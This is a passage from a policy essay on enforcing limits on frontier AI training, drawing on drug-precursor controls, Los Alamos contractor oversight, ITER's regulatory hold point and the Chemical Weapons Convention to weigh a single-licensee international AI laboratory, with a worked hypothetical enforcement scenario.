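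A cutoff in supply also affects AI developers more slowly than methamphetamine producers, because chips can be reused and drug ingredients can't. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could still complete about 12 runs of 10^26 operations a year after its owner stopped buying chips. Sales controls mostly limit growth in computing capacity, so enforcers would also have to track the chips already installed.

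Officials can combine criminal and licensing powers against a supplier. In a 2002 case against Neil Labs, a company that handled methamphetamine ingredients, the DEA arrested one man, searched the premises under both a criminal warrant and an inspection warrant, and seized several tons of chemicals. It also served an immediate suspension order on the company's president. A law requiring chip sellers to hold licenses would allow the same combination.

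The markets for the finished products differ even more. Millions of people buy illegal drugs, and a small methamphetamine lab can run on a few hundred dollars of supplies, so if police arrest one dealer, another can take over the customers. Frontier training happens at a few dozen sites at most. At the $23,000 per chip that Hao Global agreed to pay, a 100,000-chip cluster costs $2.3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. Few organizations could replace a developer the government shut down, so both licensing and prosecution are more promising for AI than for drugs.

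But illegal drug producers need new ingredients for every batch, whereas anyone with a trained model's weights can copy them without buying another chip. An 18-month disruption to the chip supply would delay new models without affecting those that already exist.

The cost of training is also falling. If better algorithms cut the cost of matching a given model by two-thirds each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. Thousands of companies could afford that, and enforcers would have to monitor much smaller chip purchases to find the few buyers planning an illegal run.

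## Enforcement when only one developer may hold a license

Some proposals would reduce the number of lawful frontier developers to one. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international laboratory that would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI models above a compute threshold. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Member countries would share the benefits and ban everyone else from such training. The suggested threshold was 10^24 operations, which the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass in about seven hours.

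Hausenloy and colleagues did not work out the legal rules for enforcing the ban. They expected member countries to need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. That is too optimistic, because cloud companies may know little about their customers' work and some developers own their data centers.

### Where the idea stands

No government has created such a laboratory, and proposals differ on whether to include one. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) paired the laboratory with a global cap on training compute. Andrea Miotti, one of the three people who proposed MAGIC, was already working at ControlAI at the time. ControlAI's British draft of 2026 has no licensed developer. It would also require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence in every country that signs, so an international project could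 not build superintelligence either.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make a single, globally monitored project one of the conditions for ending an agreement that restricts AI development. The paper warns that the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between countries.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could gradually absorb other projects, reducing the number of leading developers from perhaps four to one. Private training would stay legal, but the partnership could get the best chips first.

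Some supporters of a compute cap oppose any exemption from it. They argue that if nobody knows how to build a dangerous system safely, an international laboratory doesn't either. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the laboratory start with models no more capable than existing ones and go further only after proving them safe. Somebody would have to enforce those conditions on the laboratory, because a ban on everyone else wouldn't cover it.

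### Two targets

A single-developer regime has to control the licensee and any number of outsiders. The agency knows who and where the licensee is, and can station inspectors on its premises. Outsiders can't get a license however well they behave, so they have no license to lose and no reason to make themselves known to the agency.

| Tool | Sole licensee | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, reports and resident inspectors | Strong | No effect |
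| Hold on one training run | Strong | No effect |
| Suspension or revocation of the license | Lawful, but revocation is hard to carry out | Nothing to revoke |
| Replacing managers or the operator | Strong, but replacing the operator is slow | No effect |
| Fines | Weak if member governments fund the project | Weak if it has few assets |
| Searches, seizures and prosecution | Available only if immunity doesn't apply | Strong where police and courts can reach |
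| Reports from chip sellers and data centers | A useful cross-check | Often the first warning |

Ordinary licensing gives unlicensed developers a lawful option, because they can apply for a license. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, for example, any company could apply for a charter once the pause ended. When only one developer may hold a license, the others don't have that option, so enforcers have to rely on the criminal law and on the companies that do business with unlicensed developers.

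Some of those companies can hold licenses of their own. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is an American proposal that would license many developers. It would also require data centers and cloud companies to get a license to run hardware capable of more than 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 of the chips in the earlier example. A data center that knowingly hosted an outsider's training run could lose that license.

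### The threat to revoke the only license

If an agency licenses only one developer, revoking that license ends all lawful frontier training, whereas an agency with ten licensed developers would still have nine. Revocation would also waste much of what member governments have spent. The laboratory's researchers would need new jobs, and some might take them with an outsider.

Suppose the project is worth $100 billion to its members, and its managers skip a safety test, causing $2 billion in expected harm. The members would lose far more by closing the project than by tolerating the violation, and the managers know it. The threat of revoking the license therefore deters only violations that the members would consider worse than losing the project. The bank HSBC benefited from a similar reluctance in 2012.

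The agency needs penalties that it could realistically impose for a skipped test. It can delay a single training run, have the managers removed, or replace the organization that operates the laboratory. Managers and operators have both changed at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

### Los Alamos

The University of California began operating Los Alamos for the government in 1943. In 1988 Congress let the Department of Energy fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, but exempted seven of them by name, including the university. Jones (2001), in *Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations*, told Congress that in 1988 the laboratories' operators were reimbursed only for their costs, so they had no fee from which to pay a fine and might have quit rather than risk their own assets.

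The department still calculated fines it couldn't collect. One was for $605,000, after poor work controls exposed eight workers to airborne plutonium. From 1996 to early 2001, exempt laboratories accounted for about a third of the fines the department assessed under the program. *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2004), from the department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, lists a $770,000 penalty as "Waived by Statute" in its heading.

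Congress repealed the exemption in 2005, but only for later contracts. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a nonprofit contractor's fines still can't exceed its fees for a year. NNSA (2007) found 15 violations at Los Alamos from 2005. They would have brought a $1.1 million fine, the largest in the program's history, but the old exemption still applied.

The government could still penalize the university financially in other ways. A separate law on security violations had no such exemption, and the university agreed to pay $2.8 million after classified documents were found in a contract worker's home, according to Government Executive's *University of California agrees to Los Alamos fine* (2007). NNSA also paid the university only $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million management fee for 2004. The $5.8 million reduction was more than seven times the fine waived that year.

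An AI agency could use fee cuts in the same way, though an operator can protect itself against them when negotiating its contract. Jones reported that the university had moved more of its fee from the performance-based part to the guaranteed part because it expected security fines.

In April 2003, after scandals over theft and mismanaged property, the Department of Energy announced that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition for the first time. The laboratory's director and more than a dozen other people had already lost their jobs. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Review of the University of California's Management Contract* (2003), the subcommittee's chairman blamed the university's complacency on 60 years without competition. But officials refused to end the contract early, partly because doing so would disrupt the laboratory's work. A new operator took over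 in June 2006, more than three years after the announcement.

The new operator was a partnership that included the University of California, Exchange Monitor reports. It later failed to meet its own performance standards. NNSA still gave it an extra year to finish priority work (Kramer, *Los Alamos contract extended for another year*, 2016). The contract then went to another partnership that included the university (*UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract*, Physics Today, 2018).

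Governments can credibly threaten to replace an operator, but doing so would be slow, and there may be few qualified candidates. The US government could replace the operator of Los Alamos because it owned the laboratory and most of the staff could stay. Member governments could do the same for AI by owning the data center, chips and model weights, and hiring an operator on a fixed-term contract. They would also need to protect employees' pay and pensions during a handover. American officials worried in 2003 that experienced weapons scientists would leave, and AI researchers have many more employers to choose from.

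The project could also have two research teams, so that the agency could stop one without stopping all the work. In 2003, officials considered it essential that Los Alamos and a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, checked each other's work. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but more sites would be harder to secure.

They would also require strict nondisclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty. Those agreements should exempt reports to the regulator. At the 2003 hearing, a congressman said Los Alamos had hired two former police officers to improve its investigations and fired them when they tried to do so.

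### Immunity from courts and searches

An international project might have broader protection than the University of California did. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, organizations that the president designates have the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. American officials can't confiscate their property, or search it without an express waiver. Their employees are immune for official acts unless the organization waives that immunity. An agency could therefore lose its powers to inspect and seize as well as its power to fine.

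In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued the IFC, part of the World Bank Group, over damage from a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance. The IFC claimed complete immunity from lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7 to 1 that the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives such organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which has an exception for commercial activities. The plaintiffs still lost because lower courts later found their claims weren't based on commercial activity in the United States.

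*Jam* would help someone suing an AI project over a service it sold. It would help less with a dangerous training run, because the project could describe the run as research. *Jam* was a civil case, so it didn't decide whether prosecutors can charge an international organization with a crime. A treaty can also give an organization more immunity than the act does.

Member governments should settle the limits of the project's legal immunity before it begins. The treaty could waive immunity for inspections, stop orders and civil penalties, and require the project to waive it for employees accused of serious offenses. Without that requirement, the project's leaders might decide whether prosecutors could charge their colleagues.

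### ITER's hold point

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows that an international project can accept a national regulator. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Article 14 of their agreement requires ITER to follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and some related subjects, according to ITER's *Rules and regulations*.

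In November 2013 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set a hold point requiring ITER to get approval before welding together the first two sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, a step considered irreversible. ITER applied in March 2020 and hoped to receive approval on February 1, 2022. A week before that date, ASN told ITER that it could not yet approve the work.

World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* says ITER still had to show that a concrete slab 120 meters long was safe as built, and that its shielding would keep radiation at acceptable levels. ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* adds that the regulator, ASN, wanted more analysis of the welding. Later that year, ASN asked for a new file that also covered vessel sections whose dimensions didn't match the design.

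The regulator, ASN, reports that ITER placed the first section in the reactor pit in May 2022 and removed it for repairs in 2023. Removing it would have been much harder if ITER had already welded it to the next section. ASN achieved this outcome without fining anybody or threatening to close the project.

The example has limits. Agreeing to follow safety law is different from agreeing to face criminal charges, and a separate agreement gives ITER immunity from most court proceedings. ITER's members also had little reason to fear that an outsider would overtake them during the delay. ITER later won an exemption for its vacuum vessel from rules based on ordinary fission reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*. The exemption had a good engineering basis, because magnetic forces matter much more than pressure in the vessel.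 An AI project would ask for exemptions too, and its regulator would need engineers who could tell good requests from bad ones.

The host country would also matter. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as one option. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a global project could become powerful compared with a single member country, and a small host might hesitate to stop its work. An inspectorate that answered to all the members would have more authority, provided it could order a pause without every member's consent.

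### A treaty duty to punish outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful model for dealing with outsiders. Article VII requires each member country to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids governments to do. The criminal law must also cover the country's citizens abroad.

Under section 38 of ControlAI's British draft, nobody commits an offense solely through activities that take place wholly outside the United Kingdom. A British engineer could move to a country without a similar law and work on superintelligence there.

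The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a criminal ban with controls that resemble licensing. Companies that handle certain chemicals above set quantities have to declare them, and international inspectors visit some of their plants. A country may make small amounts of even the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, for medicine, research and protection against attack, mostly at a single approved facility. It may have no more than one metric ton of these chemicals in total. American law adds long prison sentences for using or possessing chemical weapons, and civil penalties for companies that refuse inspections or fail to keep required records.

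An AI treaty could similarly require member countries to criminalize unlicensed frontier training, make owners declare large clusters, and admit inspectors. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which countries move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers. Operating a large cluster anywhere else could then be a crime in itself. Prosecutors could charge the owner before any training began, without having to show what the chips were computing.

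The offense should be narrow, because prosecutors can use a broad one in unexpected ways. For example, federal prosecutors charged a woman under the chemical weapons law for spreading irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's mailbox, car door and doorknob, which left the rival with a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover such a local crime.

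A duty to pass criminal laws does little when the government itself is the violator. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but international investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. Article VII also doesn't bind countries that never joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes responding to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would allow countries to escalate to other ways of disrupting the work.

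### A ban, a license or a monopoly

A ban with one named exception is much easier to enforce against outsiders, because the *Ruan* defense would hardly help them when everyone can know who may train above the threshold. Governments could also copy a short, flat ban into national law more easily than a full licensing code.

The main danger may be inside the exempt laboratory, which would have the most capable models and probably the best researchers. A license can specify which tests the laboratory must pass and when it must stop, which a bare exemption from a criminal ban does not. Criminal penalties can serve as a backstop against outsiders who train without a license and managers who lie to inspectors. If member governments later wanted a second laboratory, the agency could license one under the same rules.

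Criminal bans and administrative licensing work well together, and a treaty could use both. The objection that either one entrenches the incumbent is harder to answer. Inspectors would have no other frontier laboratory to compare the licensee to, and the agency would have to hire many of its experts from that company. Critics already accuse the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of being too close to its industry, even though that industry has several competing companies. A sole licensee could also argue that any pause would help outsiders catch up, whatever its safety record.

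Time-limited contracts, public ownership and a second research team would reduce the problem, though the University of California was in the winning partnership both times the Los Alamos contract was opened to competition. Supporters of a single project therefore have to show that a monopoly, perhaps a badly supervised one, is less dangerous than several competing developers. That is plausible if the danger comes mainly from companies rushing to beat each other, but much less so if it comes from one organization controlling the most capable models.

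### Two violations in one month

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 operations everywhere except at one international laboratory, and makes it a crime to operate a large undeclared cluster. The laboratory has waived its immunity from inspections and stop orders. A company in another member country secretly assembles 10,000 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the company would reach the limit after 29 days of training.

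| Day | Outsider | Licensee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a run of 3 × 10^25 operations | Starts an approved run on 100,000 chips |
| 5 | A chip seller reports its suspicions | Training continues as planned |
| 8 | Police ask a judge for a warrant | Passes its first hold point, at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, without the required hacking test |
| 10 | Police end the job and seize the chips and checkpoints | A resident inspector notices the missing test, and the agency pauses the run |
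| 24 | Prosecutors file charges | The model passes the test, and the run restarts from the hold point |

When the police arrive, the outsider has performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the limit, so it has not yet broken the training ban. The police can still act because the undeclared cluster is illegal and the job's settings are strong evidence of an attempt to exceed the limit. If the law punished only completed runs, they might have to wait another 19 days.

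The licensee has trained for two days past its hold point, using about 7 × 10^24 operations. The agency seals the checkpoints from those days but lets the laboratory's other team keep working. The director objects that outsiders are clearly trying to catch up, and some member governments agree. But the police have just stopped the only known outsider, so the agency can safely insist on the test. The laboratory loses 16 days, including the two days of training it has to repeat.

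Investigators then discover that a deputy director had told the inspector the test was under way, although nobody had scheduled it. The member governments remove her and waive her immunity, and prosecutors in the host country charge her with making a false statement. She pleads guilty and is barred from the project. The members also cut the operator's fee and open its contract to competition when it expires, but they never seriously consider revoking the license.

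The outsider's two founders go on trial 14 months later. They say they had planned to stop just below the limit, but the job's settings show otherwise, and in one email they discuss how to keep the chips off the national register. The jury convicts both founders of attempted illegal training and operating an undeclared cluster. They go to prison, and the court confiscates the chips. It does not impose a large fine because the company has no money left.

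If the company had been in a country outside the treaty, the police could not have seized its chips on day 10. Member countries could have imposed sanctions and blocked further chip sales, but the run could still have finished around day 87. The laboratory's director would then have had a stronger argument against the pause. The agency would have had to decide whether an untested model in its own laboratory was more dangerous than a smaller model being trained abroad, which it couldn't stop.
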